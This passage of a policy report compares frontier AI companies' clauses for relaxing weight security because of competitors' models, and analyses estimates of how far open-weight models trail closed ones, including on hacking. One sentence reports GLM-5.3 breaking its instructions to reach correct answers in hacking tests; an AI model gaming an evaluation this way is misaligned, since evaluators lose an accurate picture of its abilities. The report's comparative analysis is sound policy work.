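Such comparisons are unusual in other fields. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best already in service. The nearest parallel is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several already study may add relatively little risk. Unlike AI companies, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

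### Google's two security clauses

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability but allows exceptions. For models that substantially help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for those that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

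Google can go ahead with a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges that security adequate. One ground for that judgement is that the model is protected at least as well as models of comparable ability or risk. The clause doesn't specify whose models count, how many there must be or whether they have to be public. If three rivals protected similar models at SL3 and a fourth protected one at SL2, Google could cite the fourth.

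A separate passage lets Google adjust the recommended levels. For example, it may do so when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security, because stronger protection would then bring limited benefit. This baseline is narrower than the first in one way, because the other models must be public, though these may include models that customers can only use through a service. Google may also lower the levels if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

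Google sets its threshold for danger by how much a model helps with weapons, hacking or manipulation compared with a world without generative AI, so the threshold does not depend on what rival models can do. A second or third model with the same abilities therefore crosses the same threshold as the first, but it may then need less protection.

A third clause covers only deployment safeguards against misuse by customers, not weight security. When Google decides whether it can release a dangerous model, it may consider that another company has released one at the same capability level with weaker safeguards. Google does not list competitors' safeguards among the factors in deployment decisions for models that can accelerate or automate AI research. But the clause that accepts matching weight security does apply to those models, even though Google says that unrestricted access to the most advanced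 of them could be catastrophic.

Google makes its protection depend on others because it thinks the recommended levels are effective only if the whole field applies them, and have limited social value otherwise. It emphasizes this especially for SL4, the level that would hinder research the most. Whether one company's security really helps so little when others are lax depends on who would steal the weights and what else they could get.

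Google added the comparison to its framework gradually. Williams and colleagues found no reference to competitors in the first version, from May 2024. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a version of the idea in the passage on adjusting security levels. The April 2026 version keeps that passage but raises the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to Level 2+.

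### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI attaches more conditions to a similar choice. It added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, in the second version of that policy, which was still the latest when Williams and colleagues wrote six months later. The section applies if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, and does so without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if it meets these conditions:

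- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The clause refers to safeguards in general, so OpenAI could in principle apply it to either weight security or deployment safeguards. The other developer's model doesn't have to be downloadable or even public, since developing it is enough. That would make the required confirmation difficult, because a company rarely knows exactly what a rival's internal model can do or how well the rival protects it.

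OpenAI's policies now contain both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 compares models with the tools of 2021, and this fixed baseline helps decide whether a model is dangerous. The moving baseline, in the April 2025 clause, concerns what OpenAI must do about a dangerous model when a competitor has done less.

### Anthropic's changes since 2023

Anthropic's original September 2023 policy had a much narrower exception than OpenAI's. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was bringing the world close to catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Williams and colleagues note that even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

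The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced an exception for emergencies with one for a more ordinary situation. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in this case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. The clause was still in the policy in May 2025.

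In the May 2025 revision, Anthropic also reduced its weight security requirements for reasons unrelated to competitors. Its ASL-3 standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to bypass a model's refusals with a jailbreak than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to put the specified safeguards in place unless a rival's conduct allowed it to lower them. The rewrite that month turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. They bind Anthropic mainly in the situations set out in Appendix A. The company describes its earlier policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This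 slightly overstates how unconditional the commitment was, since Anthropic had added the exception for rivals' conduct in 2024.

The new policy keeps a procedure for relying on comparisons. It applies if Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own pose high risk across the industry, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because others pose that risk anyway. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months with some redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

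The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the reports. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The procedure covers the whole decision to proceed, including weight security and deployment safeguards. It is the only company provision described here that requires approval above executive level because a decision depends on a comparison.

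### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's February 2025 framework included the comparison in its definition of danger. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and the "critical" threshold applied only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each built a model that could guide a terrorist through making a weapon, neither model would be critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. Either would be critical if it were the only such model.

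Meta has since changed the wording of its threshold from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute". Several models can each contribute substantially to the same attack, so a model no longer falls below the threshold automatically when a rival is equally capable. The change affects which models count as dangerous and therefore every measure that depends on that judgement, including the protection of weights.

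Microsoft and Amazon also compare a model with existing tools when deciding whether it is dangerous. In the 2025 frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might include other AI models, but Amazon doesn't say so. Neither passage deals directly with weight security.

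### How the provisions compare

The provisions would give different results if a company kept a closed model at SL3 and a competitor published the weights of a model that was equal in every respect. The EU's exemption would not apply, because the closed model would not be inferior to the published one. Google's clause on matching security would allow almost any reduction in security, since a published model has no weight security to match. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would be almost as easy to keep, although its other conditions would still apply. Under Meta's 2025 wording, neither model would be uniquely dangerous.

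The EU's exemption and Google's first two clauses concern only weight security, and Google's third concerns only deployment. The other provisions either cover more than weight security or affect it indirectly, by influencing whether a model is judged dangerous.

| Provision | Baseline | What changes | Who decides | What must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead (2026) | Competitors' present and expected models | Stronger case for safety, including weight security near SL4, or delay | Anthropic | Thresholds crossed and standards met, in regular public reports |
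| Anthropic, marginal risk (2026) | Competitors' models and protections | Whether to proceed despite high industry-wide risk; covers weights and deployment | Executives, plus board and Trust if the comparison is a major factor | The comparison and its role in the decision, with redactions |
| EU Code, Commitment 6 (2025) | Any one superior downloadable model | Weight-security duties lapse | The provider, under AI Office supervision | Records on request; no express duty to justify the exemption |
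| Google, security (2026) | Similar models, or public models with weaker security | Weight security may be below the recommended level | Google | No specific duty; Google aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Google, deployment (2026) | Public models at the same capability level | Deployment safeguards for misuse only | Google's internal governance body | As for Google's security clauses |
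| OpenAI, marginal risk (2025) | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards in that area; weights not singled out | OpenAI | Public acknowledgement and supporting information |
| Meta, "uniquely enable" (2025) | Any other means of carrying out the attack | Whether the model counts as critical | Meta | Nothing specified in the clause |
| Microsoft (2025) | Available tools, including open-weight models | The danger level assigned to the model | Microsoft | Nothing specified in the clause |
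| Amazon (2025) | Public research and existing tools | Whether the model counts as dangerous | Amazon | Nothing specified in the clause |

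## How far downloadable models trail closed ones

The EU's weight-security duties apply to a closed model until a better one can be downloaded, so how long they last depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Estimates published in 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. Much of that range comes from differences in which tests researchers use and how they convert scores into months.

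### How to compute a lag

Start with an open-weight model's score on some test and the date its weights came out. Then find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

lag = date the weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the machine-learning engineer Yaroslav Bulatov (posting as yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several difficult benchmarks, or standard tests. The leading open-weight model in June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

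GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier than 3.4 months suggests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60, nine points higher. The 3.4-month figure measures how much earlier another model had reached GLM-5.2's level of ability. It doesn't measure how long downloadable models would need to gain another nine points.

This kind of lag is backward-looking, because it measures how long ago a closed model reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag measures how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed model. A company that has just trained a leading model needs the forward-looking figure to know how long stealing its weights would give a thief more than downloading a free model, but nobody can measure that figure until a matching open-weight model is released.

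*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, 148 days after Fable 5's release. If no other open-weight model passed it sooner, Fable 5's lead lasted nearly five months, over 40% longer than the June lag of 3.4 months. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different indexes.

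The lag also grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, when it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December neither model had changed, but the lag had grown to 93 days. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight release prompts people to say the gap has never been smaller. They say this just after a drop, when the lag is shortest.

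### General ability

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice on its capabilities index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the index was 7 points, with a range of 0 to 14. The gap disappeared for a while in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

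From 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a margin of 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11. This is only weak evidence that the gap had widened, because the earlier estimate's range already included four months and the method had changed. The 2025 calculation averaged the lag over scores that open-weight models had already reached, while the 2026 calculation measured it day by day and so also counted the waiting time between releases.

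Epoch AI defines catching up generously. Because index scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model could pass while scoring lower in as many as 95% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

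In February 2026, Lambert, who develops open models at the research institute Ai2, also put the gap at roughly six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap through testing. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

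CAISI combined 15 benchmarks with a method from school testing. It gives each model one ability number and each question one difficulty number, and picks the numbers that best fit the observed results under this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Measuring both on the same scale lets CAISI compare models that were given partly different tests, but it assumes a single number can describe a model. An open-weight model that is strong at mathematics and weak at running long projects gets one score somewhere in between.

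Raschka's December estimate is the most recent. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points and a lag of 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release.

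Researchers also disagree about the trend. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. Lambert thinks the lag has held steady. Closed models have kept improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on Epoch AI's index, about 15 points above the best closed model of May.

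### Hacking ability

A thief who wants a model to help break into computer systems cares about its hacking skill, which has been measured better than any other dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

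The four-month gap comes from 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst with little security training to tasks that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from four months earlier.

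The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks with many steps. In one of these, "The Last Ones", the model must get through a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months behind on the narrow tasks, fell further behind in the simulated attack. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading model even when new.

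AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The cause hardly matters to an attacker, since either failure ends the break-in. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies.

CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, using different tests that asked models to solve security puzzles and build attacks on the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Because two government bodies agree, four months is a fairly solid figure for short tasks. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed model, earning 21% of the available marks for building attacks, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model in April 2026 and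 offered it only to selected security teams.

AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April. By September, one had at least come close. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's next model could also build complete attacks unaided, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They found that both models have this ability, which is a looser standard than equal scores.

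Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag using scores on Epoch AI's hacking index. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index in October 2026, scored at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Another measurement, summarised in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, had put the lag at 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5. The narrowing that AISI saw between 2025 and mid-2026 may therefore not have continued, though the three groups used different tests and Barry's figure falls inside AISI's range.

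### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the lag varies even for the same model. The last row is Z.ai's own claim about coding, which CAISI quotes and disputes.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (released 16 June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
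| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |

Part of the spread reflects real differences between skills. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, computed the lag on each of 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. Lambert expected open-weight models to stay close in coding because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

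Easy tests can hide a gap completely. On one set of school mathematics problems that CAISI used, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95%, but the problems were too easy to show which model was better. Tests that are too hard can't reliably rank weaker models. The Intelligence Index uses today's difficult benchmarks, so models from 2023 score near the bottom of the scale, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is mostly noise. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by splitting the history into eras and comparing the models of 2023 on the benchmarks that mattered then.

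Tuning a model to public benchmarks also raises its score more than its ability. In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are mostly unpublished, but by only four to six months on nine public ones. These figures rest on about 110 cases in which an open-weight model crossed a score threshold that a closed model had crossed earlier.

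The lag measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, researchers often avoid a Chinese developer's own servers and rent the open-weight model from another company, which may run it badly and lower its score. Some of the private questions have also reached closed developers, which could raise their models' scores. Neither problem obviously explains a gap twice as long, and the lag had been growing since early 2025 on both sets of benchmarks.

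CAISI's software tests support the same conclusion. On a public benchmark of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, six points below GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tasks differ in kind and difficulty, so training for the public test may not explain all of the difference between the two gaps. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's claim to have passed Opus 4.7.

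A model can score points on a test without doing the task as instructed. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions during tests of its hacking ability. Testers who check only final answers would have recorded those attempts as successes.

Scores also depend on how much computing a tester allows for each task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks they complete half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 3.1 hours, but when the testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, its score rose to 10.5 hours. If one model were tested with the smaller budget and another with the larger, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the budgets.

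Giving open-weight and closed models the same increase in tokens may not change the lag. When AISI repeated its narrow tasks with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, each open-weight model still matched the same closed one. But the price of those tokens varies widely between models. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, which helps if the model sometimes succeeds by luck but not if it always stalls at the same step.

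Smaller choices in the test set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. AISI did not make the special effort that an attacker with months to spare would make to get the best out of open-weight models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The last cause of disagreement is untested models. In October 2025 Epoch AI had too few results to score two promising open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, so the gap at that date probably looked larger than it was. Developers also keep some closed models to themselves, which makes the true gap larger than any of these figures.

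### Biology and AI research

There appears to be no published estimate of the lag in biological weapons work comparable to those for hacking. The closest is in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites a TechCrunch report on tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The tests found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague for a rule, and it combines the two subjects.

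CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were right. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions for growing a pathogen would look dangerous on that test but be of little use to a terrorist. General science benchmarks include some biology, but they test knowledge that any graduate student has. AISI says its hacking results cannot be used to judge other abilities.

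There is no comparable measurement of the ability to automate AI research either, although Anthropic's lead-based trigger depends on that ability. The closest substitute is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing working code. In mid-2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared old and new models on 19 of these problems. It found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that none had matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning models eleven months after their introduction.

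That result is old now, and short coding problems are a small part of research, but it shows that a general lag can be a very poor guide to the lag in a particular skill. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched a closed model from 130 days earlier, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. But on WeirdML, neither R1 nor the improved version of May 2025 had reached o1's level.

A developer that wants to relax its security because of a downloadable model's biology or research skills would therefore have to run the comparison itself.

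### The forecast of zero lag by 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to downloadable models' lag behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index since mid-2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, and the average lag across all 18 measures supported that doubt, as it had stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period.

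On 3 December, the day Raschka published, the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days. The forecast came closer to being right on the Intelligence Index, for which it was made. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported in October that the model had scored 55 on that index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That still left a three-point gap, and Moonshot did not release the weights until 4 November. Within a week of that, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

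A straight line was a poor tool for this forecast. If continued past December, it would have shown open-weight models reaching each new level before any closed model did, which nothing in the data supports. Individual releases also change the lag too much for a stable trend. DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind on yaroslavvb's chart when it came out in December 2024. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, which was 4.3 months behind on Raschka's chart.

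### What a rule would have to specify

Suppose a regulator required SL4 for leads of more than six months and used the current lag as its estimate of the lead. With Raschka's three months, no public model would need SL4. With Epoch AI's six to seven months on hacking, the leading models would. The regulator has to settle the following points before "six months" means anything:

- The ability and the test. The rule should name the dangerous skill, such as hacking, and use questions that developers have not seen. An independent body should run both models.
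- The start of the clock. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but never opened it to everyone at that time. A rule that counts only public releases would start later and find a shorter lag.
- The end of the clock. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, but nobody could download it until 4 November. Only the second date matters for theft.
- The standard for a match. Epoch AI's two standards gave four months and six months from the same data.
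- The budget. Both models need the same allowance of tokens or money, and it should be large enough to reflect what a serious attacker would spend.
- The date of the calculation. A lag on the day of release is shorter than the same lag a month later, and an average over several months lies somewhere between the lowest and highest values.

The strict standard for a match is safer for a rule that relaxes security. Under Epoch AI's 5% standard, a company could drop its protection because of a downloadable model that was probably worse than its own. Requiring the downloadable model to be clearly better on the relevant skill would sometimes keep protection in place longer than necessary, but unlike a theft, that mistake can be undone.

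The rule should also specify which downloadable models count. Restricting the comparison to American models would have raised the December lag from three months to six, even though a thief could also download Chinese models. Hardware may matter more than country of origin. According to Epoch AI, models small enough for a home computer take up to a year to match the frontier, so a criminal without data-centre chips may trail it by much more than the headline lag.

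Finally, the regulator has to specify which version of the index to use. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, and its successor scored 53 in October, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions. Epoch AI's scores also shift. GPT-5 led DeepSeek's May 2025 R1 by 10.4 points in Epoch's October 2025 data, but by 7.8 points in its May 2026 data. That lead would have fallen below a 10-point security threshold without anyone releasing or changing a model.

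## Estimating a lead when rivals keep models private

Published estimates of the gap between models cover only models that outsiders have been able to test. Many of the strongest models are internal, so a developer doesn't know its rivals' best scores, and a regulator may not know the developer's either. Whether the resulting estimate of the lead is too high or too low depends on who makes it and which baseline they use.

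### Which way secrecy biases the estimate

The invented example from earlier shows this with two changes. The company's internal model still scores 160, a rival's public model 154 and the best downloadable model 146. But the only hidden model is now one from the same rival that scores 158, and the company also has a public model that scores 153.

The company can see the rival's 154-point model but not the 158-point one, so it calculates a lead of 6 points over the best model anywhere when its true lead is 2. Measurement error aside, the company can only overestimate its lead, because a rival's best model is never worse than the best one it has released. If a rule required SL4 for any lead of more than 4 points, the company would pay for SL4 even though its true lead didn't require it.

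A regulator without access to internal models tends to underestimate the company's lead. It compares the company's public model with the best downloadable one and finds a lead of 7 points, when the internal model leads by 14. If downloadable models gain 2 points a month, the regulator's estimate is three and a half months instead of seven. A rule requiring SL4 for leads of more than six months would then leave the internal model at SL3.

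| Who estimates, and against which baseline | Calculation | Estimated lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, against the best model anywhere | 160 − 154 | 6 | 2 |
| A regulator, against the best model anywhere | 153 − 154 | −1 | 2 |
| The company, against the best downloadable model | 160 − 146 | 14 | 14 |
| A regulator, against the best downloadable model | 153 − 146 | 7 | 14 |

The error in each row is the number of points the rival is hiding minus the number the company is hiding from whoever makes the estimate. When a regulator compares two closed companies, the hidden points partly cancel. The rival hides 4 points and the company hides 7, so the estimate is only 3 points too low. The downloadable model has no hidden points, so the regulator's estimate of the company's lead over it is too low by the full 7.

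A developer that knows about its own bias can overcorrect. Suppose the company assumes that its rivals' private models match its score of 160, and it drops SL4 while it is still 2 points ahead of the best rival and 14 ahead of any model a criminal can download. It could hardly disprove its assumption, since it cannot test models it has never seen, and a company that finds security expensive has a strong incentive to believe it. Secrecy also makes it hard to trigger Anthropic's lead-based commitment, which requires clear evidence about competitors.

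### Why downloadable models are easier to compare with

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement, but ran its listed evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with the companies. METR can test a closed model independently only after the public has access to it.

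A regulator that measures a company's lead over open-weight models needs internal scores only from that company. Measuring its lead over the best model anywhere would require honest disclosures from every serious developer in the world, including those in hostile states.

The result still depends on how hard the tester tries. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements in ability that don't come from a better base model. A tester who gives a downloaded model too small a budget or poor tools will underrate it. This is the safer mistake, because it makes the company's lead look larger and so leads to more protection.

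A company that wants to relax its security can produce the opposite error by testing the downloadable model thoroughly and its own model carelessly. If careless testing took 4 points off the company's score, its measured lead would shrink from 14 points to 10. At 2 points a month, that is a five-month lead, so the six-month rule would no longer apply. The baseline can also rise without a new release, because someone may publish better tools for running a model that people downloaded months ago.

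Imminent releases are the other remaining problem. As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, customers could use Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. The gap lasted eleven days in July 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A company that relaxed its security on the day Kimi K3 was announced would have acted too early. The paper recommends recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when customers get access, when its weights are published, and when a particular kind of user could run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so the last date may be much later for a lone criminal than for a state.

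### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

Published dates show how long developers kept several recent models private. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to its system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to selected partners. The general public had to wait for Fable 5, the restricted consumer version of Mythos 5, which came out in early June according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026).

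Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. Earlier, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

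Epoch AI measures progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, which gives a rough way to convert these periods into points. Astra's 27 days correspond to about 1 point and Mythos Preview's six weeks to 1.6. Six months of secrecy would correspond to 7 points at the current pace. The rival in the example is hiding 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress.

These conversions may be too low, because companies have the most reason to hold back a model when it is a large improvement. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the company's progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysis splits the trend. At those rates, keeping a model private for six weeks would hide 3 to 7 points of progress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI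 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

The dates show that comparisons of public models were out of date for weeks at a time in 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how many points those comparisons were off by, because outsiders had no comparable scores for the unreleased models during those weeks. An early internal version may have been weaker than the one the company announced. However, OpenAI disclosed its findings about Astra on 7 August, 27 days before release, so the model must have existed for longer than that.

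The cases also leave out every model that a company has never mentioned, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. Epoch AI's data include one partial exception, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a May 2026 system marked as unreleased, with no score.

It is unclear whether companies are keeping models private for longer before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this period at weeks or months for the most capable systems and suggests it has probably shortened for more recent models. But it also expects companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since these would help competitors too. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on this in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a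 public release.

Twenty interviews are weak evidence about what companies will do, but one participant described how the gap could become permanent. A company would train a large model, use it to train smaller and cheaper ones, and sell only those. Comparisons of public products would never include the large model.

A public model can also have a more dangerous internal version. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds, including versions without refusals and versions that researchers have fine-tuned to bring out harmful abilities. It warns that companies may never test some of these versions. If they don't, even the developer doesn't know the score of a model that a thief could steal.

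### What developers and regulators can find out

#### Estimates of computing power

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing power used to train models whose developers don't disclose it. It can calculate the figure when it knows the hardware and the training time, but for many language models it has to estimate it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI checked this benchmark method on models with known training compute and found the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

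Working backwards from scores can't reveal a hidden model, because a hidden model has no published scores. Knowing how many chips a rival owns is more useful, since that limits the size of any secret training run. But the chip count only weakly limits the model's ability. Kimi K2.5, for example, outscored Grok 4, which was much more expensive to train.

#### Published test results and press reports

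Developers publish test results for most major releases, and occasionally for a model that few people can use. Anthropic first published a system card for a model it had not made generally available with Mythos Preview. However, each company chooses its own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, but Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that Fable 5 had no published result to compare it with.

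Even a developer with full access to its own model may struggle to place it on a common scale with rivals' models. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, but most are internal and only a few connect its models to those of other companies. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch AI's. A lead also becomes harder to measure as it grows, because fewer tests are hard enough. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score especially uncertain.

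Press reports sometimes reveal that a rival has a private model. Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced hacking abilities for a small group of partners. Anthropic could learn from the report that it might soon have competition, but not how strong the product was. A company that cut its security because of such a report would be relying on one anonymous source.

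#### Testing by other companies and by governments

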